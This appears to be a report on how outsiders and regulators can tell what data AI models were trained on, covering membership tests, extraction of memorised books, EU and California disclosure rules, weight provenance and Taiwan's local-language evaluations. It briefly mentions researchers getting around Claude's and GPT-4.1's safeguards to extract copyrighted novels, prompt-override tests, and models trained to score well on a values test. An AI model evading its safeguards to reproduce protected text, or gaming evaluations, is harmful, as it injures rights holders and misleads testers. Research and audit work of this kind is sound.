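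Authors could instead compare a published text with their own unpublished drafts. Maini and colleagues suggested this, but Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also affects other texts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list, so he could just as well have been called Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other free sources but on none of the novels. The model still assigns a higher probability to the published sentences than to the same sentences about Leo Osborne, because its training data included encyclopedia pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the novels.

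Banaei and colleagues found that training also made research papers they had kept out of the training data more predictable, probably because the model had seen similar papers. Log loss on these papers fell by 0.042 per token. Including a paper in training lowered its loss by only another 0.023. An auditor without unused papers from the same source could easily mistake the larger effect for proof that a paper was used.

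The objection seems decisive against an outsider who tests a closed model, but it is weaker when the developer cooperates. A developer could set aside a random sample of its data before training, and an auditor could measure the false-positive rate on that sample, though the auditor would have to trust that the developer left it out. Newer statistical methods still need texts known to be absent from the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method designed to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged documents, but the method requires a set of similar documents that somebody has confirmed to be absent.

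### Testing a whole collection

Copyright disputes usually concern a body of work, such as a newspaper's archive. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts. In the version by Maini and colleagues, an author supplies a suspect set of published texts and a comparison set of similar, unpublished ones. A neutral party computes several membership scores for every text. It uses half of each set to train a simple program that weights the scores to separate the two sets as well as possible. It then applies those weights to the other half and uses a t-test to check whether the difference between the two sets is larger than chance would explain.

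Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pile, a public collection of training text, with models whose developers had kept part of it out of training. The test detected the training texts in every subset of the Pile with a p-value below 0.1, and it raised no false alarms when neither set had been used in training. But a threshold of 0.1 favors the accuser, because it allows a false alarm in one of every ten cases where the text was not used, even if every assumption holds. The neutral party also needs token probabilities, and a court or regulator might have to order their disclosure. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a variant that does not use them, but it doesn't work if the developer used less than half of the collection.

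Pooling helps because chance differences between texts tend to cancel out. In the OLMo experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² = 12.3 pairs, so thirteen are enough. The number depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
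|---|---|---|
| Published version from before the last training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Banaei and colleagues warn that this holds only if each of the thirteen documents has a matching document that was not used in training. If the comparison set is badly chosen, adding more documents only increases the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that small differences between blog posts by the same author caused many false alarms. It points out that a dishonest author could exploit this by supplying a different kind of text for comparison. Its remedy is to have a language model write the comparison texts.

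*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), from NASK, a national research institute in Poland, tested whether an auditor could use three such methods to tell that a developer had trained on a benchmark. Across 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. In the easiest task, with comparison texts from the same source, the original method was right 28 times out of 32. The method with machine-written comparison texts was right 12 times, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a model to imitate them well. The third method measures whether showing the model other examples from the same dataset improves its predictions. It flagged every set in this task, whether or not the model had trained on it, so it was right half the time.

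A company accused of training on a collection of documents may want to prove that it did not. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) compares how two models rank the documents in a collection by difficulty. If the developer did not use the collection, the rankings should be very similar. The method was reliable on all the datasets and models in the paper. However, training on a document once changes its loss very little, so the rankings might also stay similar if the developer had used each document once.

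### Planted markers

Choosing part of a text at random solves the comparison problem. Suppose a publisher makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in its articles before putting them online. Later, a tester measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not use the articles, the hidden string is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being among the ten lowest losses is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the false-positive rate for a place among the k lowest of n strings is at most k/n, which can be calculated without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound proof, provided that the string is meaningless and that its choice did not influence anything else in the training data.

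Such a test rarely raises a false alarm, but it can easily miss a marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid sequences of text in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect sequences repeated 100 times in a book. Repeating a 100-token sequence 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, but this added 100,000 tokens to the book, about the length of the average book in the experiment. Larger models appear to retain markers better. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, for hashes, which are long random-looking codes that already occur in web text. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data.

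These tests still need the model's token probabilities. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a marker that a tester can detect from outputs alone, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. It worked in experiments on fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset and each text has more influence. The marked benchmarks remained usable for testing models, so the method might suit a public tester that wants to know whether developers have trained on its question bank. But markers can't help with anything already published, and a developer that removes repeated strings from its data may remove the markers too.

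### Getting the text back out

Sometimes a model has memorised a text so well that it can reproduce it, and a tester can check for this using only the model's answers. In the standard extraction test, researchers take 100 tokens of a known text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. If a model that had never seen the passage could guess each token correctly half the time, it would get all 50 right about once in 10^15 attempts. Long, exact reproduction is therefore convincing evidence that the model was trained on the text, even without a comparison set, as long as the text is hard to predict and the prompt doesn't give it away.

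*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised far more of some books than the researchers expected. Commercial products have filters and training meant to stop them reproducing memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025 and recovered long passages from all four. It recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0%, part of the first chapter, from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

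Extracting a book's text from a model proves that the text was in the training data in some form. It does not show whether the developer bought the book, took it from a pirate site or collected passages that other websites had quoted. A model's good summary of a book proves less, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on a text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had memorised the second. A different prompt might have worked. The developer may also have trained the model on a text that it never memorised, as probably happens with most texts that appear only once in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts they could extract and those that membership tests could identify, so a model may do well on one kind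 of test and badly on the other.

Courts have mostly considered what a model can output. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American judgments, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which found that training a language model can, within limits, be fair use, a defence against claims of copyright infringement. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could produce infringing copies of their books. Extracting text from the models might have supplied that evidence, which a membership test would not have done. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that both the extracted text and the memorised copy in the weights can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

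### Public projects

A failed attempt to extract personal data from a model can have legal consequences. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that the European Union's data protection law covers a model if someone could extract personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), a developer who wants to show that the law doesn't apply must very often demonstrate that the model resists privacy attacks.

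PANAME, launched in June 2025, is an 18-month project to build software for these demonstrations. CNIL leads it and provides the legal framework, and a government office called PEReN writes most of the software. The national cybersecurity agency contributes its knowledge of attacks, and a public research programme provides scientific direction. The partners want to replace scattered research code with a common library, at least partly open source, that companies can use cheaply.

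In early 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to test the library on their own models, unpaid. Applicants had to state which attacks they wanted to run, such as membership inference or training data reconstruction, and whether the library could load their model directly or had to go through an internal interface. They could also say whether they could supply reference models. Testing was to start with a workshop in April, and the partners planned to publish the library in the autumn.

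Because the volunteers test their own models, they can have access to the weights, the training data and texts they know they left out, which outsiders lack. They can then measure a test's false-positive rate and how many training texts it misses. But a model counts as anonymous only if the attacks fail, and a failed attack is weak evidence because a better one could later succeed on the same model. Somebody will also have to decide how low an attack's success rate must be before extraction is no longer "reasonably likely".

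In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) of the Open Data Institute examined whether AI developers were using the government's data, so that officials could plan what to publish. They made models including Llama 3.1 "forget" 20 government web pages, mostly about welfare benefits, through further training that raises the loss on those pages while keeping it steady on other text. They then compared the models' errors on 18 questions about benefits before and after this training. They concluded that the government's websites are an important source for language models, though more so for some subjects than others. In a second experiment, they checked whether models knew facts from the datasets on the government's open data portal and found that the portal is not an important source.

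The first experiment needs access to the model's weights. It measures how much the answers depend on the information, which is not quite the same as whether the developer used those pages. Charities explain the same benefits on their own sites, and the forgetting procedure may also remove what the model learned there. Developers may still have trained on the portal's tables despite the second result, because a model trained on a table of figures only once may retain almost nothing of it.

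### Where the weights came from

Developers can also download an open-weight model, train it further and release it under a new name. In August 2026, CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a new version of Genmod, a public tool for exploring how such models descend from one another.

Copying another model's weights is often easier to detect than training on a particular text. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two independently trained models will not have millions of nearly identical weights. A tester who has both sets can compare them directly, and a close match is strong evidence of copying. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that nothing was copied, because long retraining can blur the resemblance. Comparing weights also won't reveal that a developer trained a new model on another model's answers, since this copies no weights.

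South Korea has made a model's origin a condition of state support. Its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to develop national AI models. According to The Investor, the models are meant to be fully domestic and trained from scratch. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the Telecommunications Technology Association, both public-sector bodies, oversee the project. The first evaluation, announced on January 15, 2026, combined benchmarks with assessments by experts and users, and the ministry also judged whether each model was original.

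LG AI Research came first overall, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The government had planned to drop one team but dropped two. Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round* reports that NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud failed on originality because, according to Digital Today, its model contained existing weights that Naver had trained further. The weights belonged to an encoder, a component that converts input such as images into numbers the rest of the model can process.

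The dispute was over how much a team may reuse and still claim to have built a model "from scratch". Comparing weights can show that an encoder came from elsewhere, but it can't settle whether a model with a borrowed encoder is a national model. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluation did not take Naver's explanation into account and that teams had ten days to object. It also reports that the ministry would recruit another team and that eliminated teams could apply. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that officials considered differentiated standards and separate points for training from scratch for the second round. A team could then lose points for a borrowed part without necessarily being eliminated. Money Today (2026) reports that on August 18 the ministry advanced LG AI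 Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, the three teams that passed the first round, to the third.

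## What do published summaries of training data show?

Outsiders can seldom prove what data a developer used, but the developer usually knows. Governments have therefore begun to require developers to publish this information. These requirements took effect in the European Union on August 2, 2025, and in California on January 1, 2026. Under both laws, the public gets the developer's own description rather than the data itself, so readers have to judge how much the description contains and whether it is true.

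### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires everyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including those who give it away, to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The form covers data from every stage of training, but not the documents that an application looks up while answering a question.

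| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may describe generally or omit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version, date of EU release, any existing model it modified | – |
| Overall data | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video; latest collection date | Types of content, languages; exact amounts and proportions |
| Public datasets | Name of and link to every "large" dataset | All smaller datasets |
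| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images, audio or video | Licensors and titles |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if already publicly known | All others |
| Crawled websites | Names of crawlers, collection period, top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other sites, single pages and works |
| User data | Whether conversations with the model or data from other services went into training | Which services, and how much data |
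| Synthetic data | Names of the models that wrote it, if they are on the market | Other models used |
| Processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of the filters |

The size bands hardly distinguish one model from another. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, was in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

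A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, that is 300 billion tokens. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 100 tokens each has 1 million tokens. A developer can train on the benchmark and fill in the summary correctly without naming the benchmark, so the summary won't help a public tester find out whether a model was trained on the tester's questions.

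The rule on websites sounds stricter, but it leaves room for choice. If a crawler collected text from ten million domains, the developer has to list a million of them, though a small company can stop at 1,000. The form does not specify how to compare a page of text with an hour of video. Ranking by file size could put video sites ahead of newspapers, and another measure could reverse the order. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), a critique by a group that had proposed its own form, warns that developers can choose the measure that reveals least. The group wanted a separate list for each type of data, so that a single ranking could not hide the main sources of images.

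The Commission says the answers can be general to protect trade secrets. Developers need not publish the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and they can be brief about licensed data because the rights holders signed the agreements. A publisher that sold its archive knows about the sale, but the journalists who wrote the articles may not. For websites missing from the list, the Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer when a rights holder asks whether they scraped a particular domain.

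The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty to publish a summary since August 2, 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

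### What developers have filed

In the first months, large developers mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only short passages about training data in the documents that OpenAI, Google and Mistral published with models released after the duty took effect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, all from smaller developers. It also assesses a similar document, without the official title, for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

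More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by August 7 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Many mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated editions they had used. Some summaries were also hard to find because the EU has no central register. OpenAI, for example, linked to its summary from a general help page.

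Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. By the start of December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The count of 46 is uncertain because related models may share a summary if its content would be identical. The lab had graded 64 of the summaries for transparency. Six, from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha, got an A or A+. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta got better than a C+.

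### Reading one summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical filing by a large developer. Where the form calls for a list of domain names, OpenAI describes types of websites, beginning with "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories, legal and government resources". It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot.

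Suppose a regional newspaper wants to know whether OpenAI trained the model on its articles. It can search its server logs for visits by GPTBot and look up its site in Common Crawl's public index. If both searches find matches, OpenAI probably had the articles. But the summary does not identify which edition of Common Crawl OpenAI used, and OpenAI filtered the data before training, so the newspaper still can't tell whether the model was trained on them. The most useful detail in the summary is the crawler's name, which the newspaper can use to block future visits.

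A regulator can learn more from the document, mainly by looking for gaps and oddities. The regulator can see that the list of domains is missing without knowing anything about the data. OpenAI also gives the collection period for crawled material as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest material, or the dates refer to something other than collection.

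The answers about user data also need careful reading. OpenAI ticked "no" for interactions with the AI model and "yes" for data from its other services, giving ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as examples. People use ChatGPT by talking to OpenAI's models. The "no" makes sense if the question covers only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users before its release, but a ChatGPT user who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used data from ChatGPT.

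Comparing summaries shows that some answers received little thought. OpenAI describes its private datasets in a single sentence about partnerships covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The same sentence, with a different model name, appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. Readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI bought new data between models.

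### Scoring disclosure

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the European form down into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights it by importance. The weighted scores produce separate percentages for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus came top of the first five with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 got 33% and 25%.

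The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers much more than data. It scores the developers of foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-two concern the resources used to build a model, including the size, sources, licences and copyright status of the data, as well as wages and computing power. Another 33 concern the model itself, and 35 concern its distribution and use. In the first edition, published in October 2023, developers scored 37 on average.

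Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 58, but the method had changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. Those developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the researchers attribute much of the rise to these disclosures. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the change in companies doesn't explain the rise, but the five that declined to submit reports might well have lowered the average if they had been included.

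Developers did worst on the resources used to build their models, where they satisfied 46% of the indicators. A company could disclose nothing about data, labour or computing and still score 68, ten points above the average, by satisfying every other indicator. Anyone interested in training data therefore needs the separate scores.

The 2025 edition reported that the average score had fallen to 40 and that companies were especially opaque about training data. It described the fall as a loss of earlier progress. But it also added indicators on how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so some of the fall may come from harder questions and less open companies.

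Neither scoring system measures honesty. One of the qualities Blankvoort and colleagues score is correctness, defined as accurate and reliable information. In AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI gets 100% for correctness on its private datasets, which the evaluators could not inspect, and 0% for clarity. Elsewhere the evaluators, who were checking the form, took off correctness points for inexact dates and a missing link.

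A developer can raise its transparency score by falsely answering that it used no data of some kind, because the evaluators then don't count the follow-up questions against it. OpenAI, which acknowledged using customers' data, got 74% for transparency in that section. Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, whose developers ticked "no", all got 100%, though there is no reason to doubt their answers.

### Checking the answers against the records

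Some false answers might be found without much effort. A website's logs may show crawling that a developer denies, and an employee may report a false form through the AI Office's whistleblower channel. A test of the model can occasionally reveal a false answer too, for instance when the model recites a book its developer denies using. Systematic checking requires the developer's records, which aren't part of the European form.

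The easiest step would be for developers to give a regulator hashes of their data files before training. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, so the hashes would reveal almost nothing about the data. An inspector could later use them to confirm that the files a developer showed were the same ones. But this wouldn't prove that the developer trained on those files, or that it used no others.

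An inspector could compare a published summary with the training logs and notice a folder of books that the summary omits. The logs record which data the model processed at each step, the software settings, and when engineers saved copies of the model. But the developer writes the logs, and could edit them afterwards without detection unless it deposited their hashes during training. The logs also reveal the order and proportions of the data, which a company may regard as its most valuable secret.

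An auditor with access to the company could search the stored data for particular works, interview engineers, and compare the files with purchase contracts and crawler records. Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so the auditor would have to rely on searches and samples. Such an audit takes weeks of skilled work and exposes personal data and licensed material to another organisation. The auditor also sees only the storage that the company gives them access to.

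In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stricter method, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer commits itself in advance to the data, their order, the code and the random numbers that set the initial weights. It also saves copies of the model throughout training. The auditor then picks segments of the training run at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks whether the weights come out the same. If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor repeats k of them, the chance of hitting at least one is about

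1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. An auditor who repeats 300 segments at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. Repeating them takes 3% of the original computing, or $6 million if the original computing cost $200 million. If all the undeclared data is in one segment, the chance of finding it falls to 3%. The developer also has to keep a copy of the model for each segment. At two bytes per weight, 10,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights would fill 20,000 terabytes.

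The comparison also can't be exact because the chips round their calculations, so the auditor has to accept small differences in the weights. A few undeclared articles scattered through the data might change the weights no more than rounding does. The method is therefore better suited to catching a large undeclared source than to settling a single author's complaint. It also misses indirect copying, in which one model learns from books and then writes the training text for another. To detect that, the auditor would have to examine the first model as well.

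### California's law and the case for secrecy

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover subjects including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. Developers can give the number of data points as a broad range. Unlike the EU, California provides no form. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised, with no details of particular datasets.

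In late 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company argued that the law is too vague, would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, and forces it to give away valuable information without compensation. xAI also invoked its right to free speech, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

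In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes the judge's objection that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where several groups filed briefs supporting California in July.

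Developers have a real interest in keeping the details of their training data private. Finding good sources, choosing their proportions and filtering out poor material takes years of experiments, and a competitor who could read the results would avoid much of that work. A detailed list of sources could also attract lawsuits, including over uses that a court would later find lawful.

A lawyer quoted in the Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* replies that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public may know about them. Open Future adds that secrecy protects established companies from competition. The European filings also provide some evidence. Aleph Alpha, a commercial developer, got an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness for its Kolibri-1 model.

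The argument for secrecy seems strongest for proportions and filters, which a regulator could examine in confidence. It is much weaker for the names of crawled websites, since site owners can often see the crawler in their own logs. xAI has itself filed a European summary for its Grok 4.5 model, and Maynard found that the company ticked "yes" for all six types of source. Such general answers probably tell competitors very little, but they are also not much help to a newspaper.

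## How do public bodies test local knowledge and language?

The European summaries of training data list the languages in a model's training text but not how much text is in each. A benefits office in Glasgow can't tell from such a summary whether a chatbot knows the rules that apply to its clients, so it has to ask the chatbot about them. Taiwan's government, a British research institute and an international network of public testers have each built tests of this kind, but they differ on what counts as a right answer.

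### Why a good English score may not carry over

Many English benchmarks consist of mathematics, science or programming problems, which have the same answers everywhere, but facts such as the income limit for a housing benefit vary from place to place. A model learns these facts from text about each place, so it may not know them if its training data contained little such text.

In places that share a language with a larger neighbour, a model may also give answers that fit the neighbour instead. People in Taiwan write Chinese in traditional characters, while people in mainland China use simplified ones. Most of the Chinese text used to train the leading global models comes from Simplified Chinese web pages, according to TechNews's summary of a Nikkei Asia report (2026). Software can easily convert the characters, but the vocabulary also differs, and "software" itself is *ruanti* in Taiwan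 and *ruanjian* on the mainland. A model might also describe mainland law in fluent Traditional Chinese, a mistake that a reader in Taipei is less likely to notice than a strange word.

The shortage of local text became a political issue in October 2023, when a Taiwanese research body withdrew a model tuned for Traditional Chinese, apparently because of disputed output. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, opened an inquiry. Its report, *調查報告*, criticises the government for leaving the team behind TAIDE, a publicly funded model, to gather text largely by itself. The team had only 58 datasets from public bodies.

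In December 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a collection of licensed Taiwanese text for training models. Yam News's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026) reports that it grew from 0.6 billion to 6.5 billion tokens in a year. But about 3.5 billion of those tokens came from the environment ministry. They include research on water quality and climate, which probably won't help a model advise tenants.

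### Writing the questions

Translating an existing English benchmark is the cheapest way to build a test in another language, and it lets testers compare scores between languages. But a question about small-claims courts in Ohio, translated into Telugu, doesn't test knowledge of courts where Telugu is spoken. Questions written locally can test that knowledge, though they cost more, and one country's set may be harder than another's, which would make scores difficult to compare.

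Test builders also need an answer key. School examinations come with official answers, and for a question about benefits the key can be the rule in force on a stated date. A program can mark multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, but users don't give a chatbot four options to choose from. Open answers need a human marker or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers). A judge trained mostly on mainland text may accept the mainland rule as correct, so it needs to be given the answer key.

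### Taiwan's evaluation centre

The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) in December 2023. The center would begin with language models and charge nothing at first, according to ECCT's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre* (2023). The ministry's draft guideline of March 2024 lists ten qualities to evaluate: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. It gives test steps for only the five below.

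| Quality | What testers do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compile a list of words peculiar to Taiwan and check whether the model's output uses them |
| Reliability | Check whether the model can pick out the keywords of a short text and cope with wrong or swapped characters |
| Security | Enter text that tries to override the model's instructions or extract them |
| Privacy | Check whether answers contain data such as identity card, telephone or credit card numbers |
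| Fairness | Change a detail such as age, religion or occupation in a question and check whether the answer stays the same |

The accuracy test is the only one of the five aimed at local language. The guideline defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but a model could pass the test by writing *ruanti* in a sentence that is wrong about the software. The guideline is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It recommends the tests for high-risk language-model products, such as those that screen job applicants. It puts chatbots in a lower-risk class and lets their makers decide whether to test them.

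A laboratory runs the centre's tests, and a separate body, the verifier, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南*, a secondary account, identifies the first laboratory as part of the Industrial Technology Research Institute and the verifier as the National Institute of Cybersecurity. It also describes a free practice round with about 1,725 public questions, followed by a formal test with a private question bank. Separating the two roles makes it harder for a laboratory to pass a client that should fail. It offers less protection against a badly designed test, because the same two institutes carried out the work on the draft guideline, according to its cover.

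A certificate shows that a particular product passed the centre's tests. The guideline requires developers to submit settings such as the temperature, so that the tested configuration matches the one under review. A different configuration, or an application built on the model, could behave differently. Companies may advertise more than a certificate shows. In October 2025 the Taiwanese company APMIC announced that its model ACE-1-24B had passed. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* presents the model as a more secure option for finance, government and manufacturing, and mentions explainability among the qualities the centre tests. The draft guideline had no explainability test for language models, although the centre may have added one since. None of the draft's five tests would show whether the model gives sound answers about banking rules.

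### The rankings

AIEC also publishes rankings based on three criteria: comprehension of Traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society, and alignment with Taiwan's values. Taiwan News reported that the centre had assessed 163 models by the end of July 2026 and planned to evaluate specialised legal and financial models too. It can cover so many partly because it can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as Audrey Tang, the digital minister who opened the centre, told developers.

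The results published on September 2, 2026 covered 188 models. *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model from the Taiwanese company Yating. According to the digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, Yating's model has 30 billion parameters, while each of the top three has more than a trillion.

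For the first two criteria, the ministry used Chinese and social studies questions from the last five years of a university entrance examination, as Chiu (2026) reports in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！*. This choice is sensible in some ways, because local teachers and academics know the material, the answers are official, and nobody wrote the questions to favour a particular model. But an entrance examination is designed to separate stronger students from weaker ones, so it leaves out what every eighteen-year-old in Taiwan already knows and a foreign model may not, such as how to see a doctor with a health insurance card. The Chinese paper also tests classical literature, which mainland schools teach too, so a model can earn some marks without knowing anything specific to Taiwan.

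The three foreign models at the top may have learned a lot about Taiwan, because very large models pick up more from rare text. Their training data may also have included the examination papers, which are public. Testers could check for this by comparing each model's score on old papers with its score on papers written after the model's release.

The order of the models also depends on chance. If the test had 250 questions and a model got 90% of them right, the margin of error would be nearly four percentage points either way. Among 188 models, many neighbours in the ranking would be closer than that. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that the model was in the top five in the results published on May 6, 2026. In September APMIC was in the top twenty but not the top four. New competitors, new questions or chance could explain such a change.

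### Who writes the key to a question about values?

The third criterion has no official answer sheet. The ministry chose subjects, such as democratic institutions, on which it believes Taiwanese society broadly agrees. Lin said the questions cover matters on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. His example was the relationship between the media and the government. In Taiwan the expected answer is that the press checks those in power, whereas in China it serves as the government's mouthpiece.

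Agreement between parties is a better basis for an answer key than the opinion of whichever party governs, but it limits what the score can show. The test leaves out questions that divide people in Taiwan, so a high score is not evidence that a model treats both sides of a domestic dispute fairly. It also leaves out values that Taiwan and China share, so it measures how far a model departs from Beijing's positions as much as how well it reflects life in Taiwan.

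Someone still has to decide that a consensus exists and turn it into questions with right answers. The ministry did not explain in its announcement how it did this. Tang had earlier described a plan to work out with the whole of society which models fit its norms, "instead of government dictating what is acceptable or not". A representative survey would be one way to identify a consensus. It would need a rule for how much agreement is enough, since 95% of people may support free elections while 60% support a particular limit on speech. It would also have to reach people who mainly use a language other than Chinese. Tang counts more than twenty national languages in Taiwan, but the published criteria name only Traditional Chinese.

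Models from developers outside Taiwan can also score well for values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came top on this criterion in an earlier round with 42 models, according to Meishi Journal, and ACE-1 came top in May, according to APMIC. A developer that knows which answers the centre prefers can train its model to give them, and the model may then score well without knowing more about Taiwan. Unlike China's tests of political content, the rankings do not decide who may offer a service, so the main reward for such training is publicity.

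### Knowing, applying and agreeing

The three criteria partly separate abilities that a single score would combine. A model can recall a fact, such as which benefits exist in Scotland. It can apply the fact to a user's situation, by noticing that a user who mentions Glasgow lives in Scotland. It can also agree with an official or widely held position, such as that the press should scrutinise the government.

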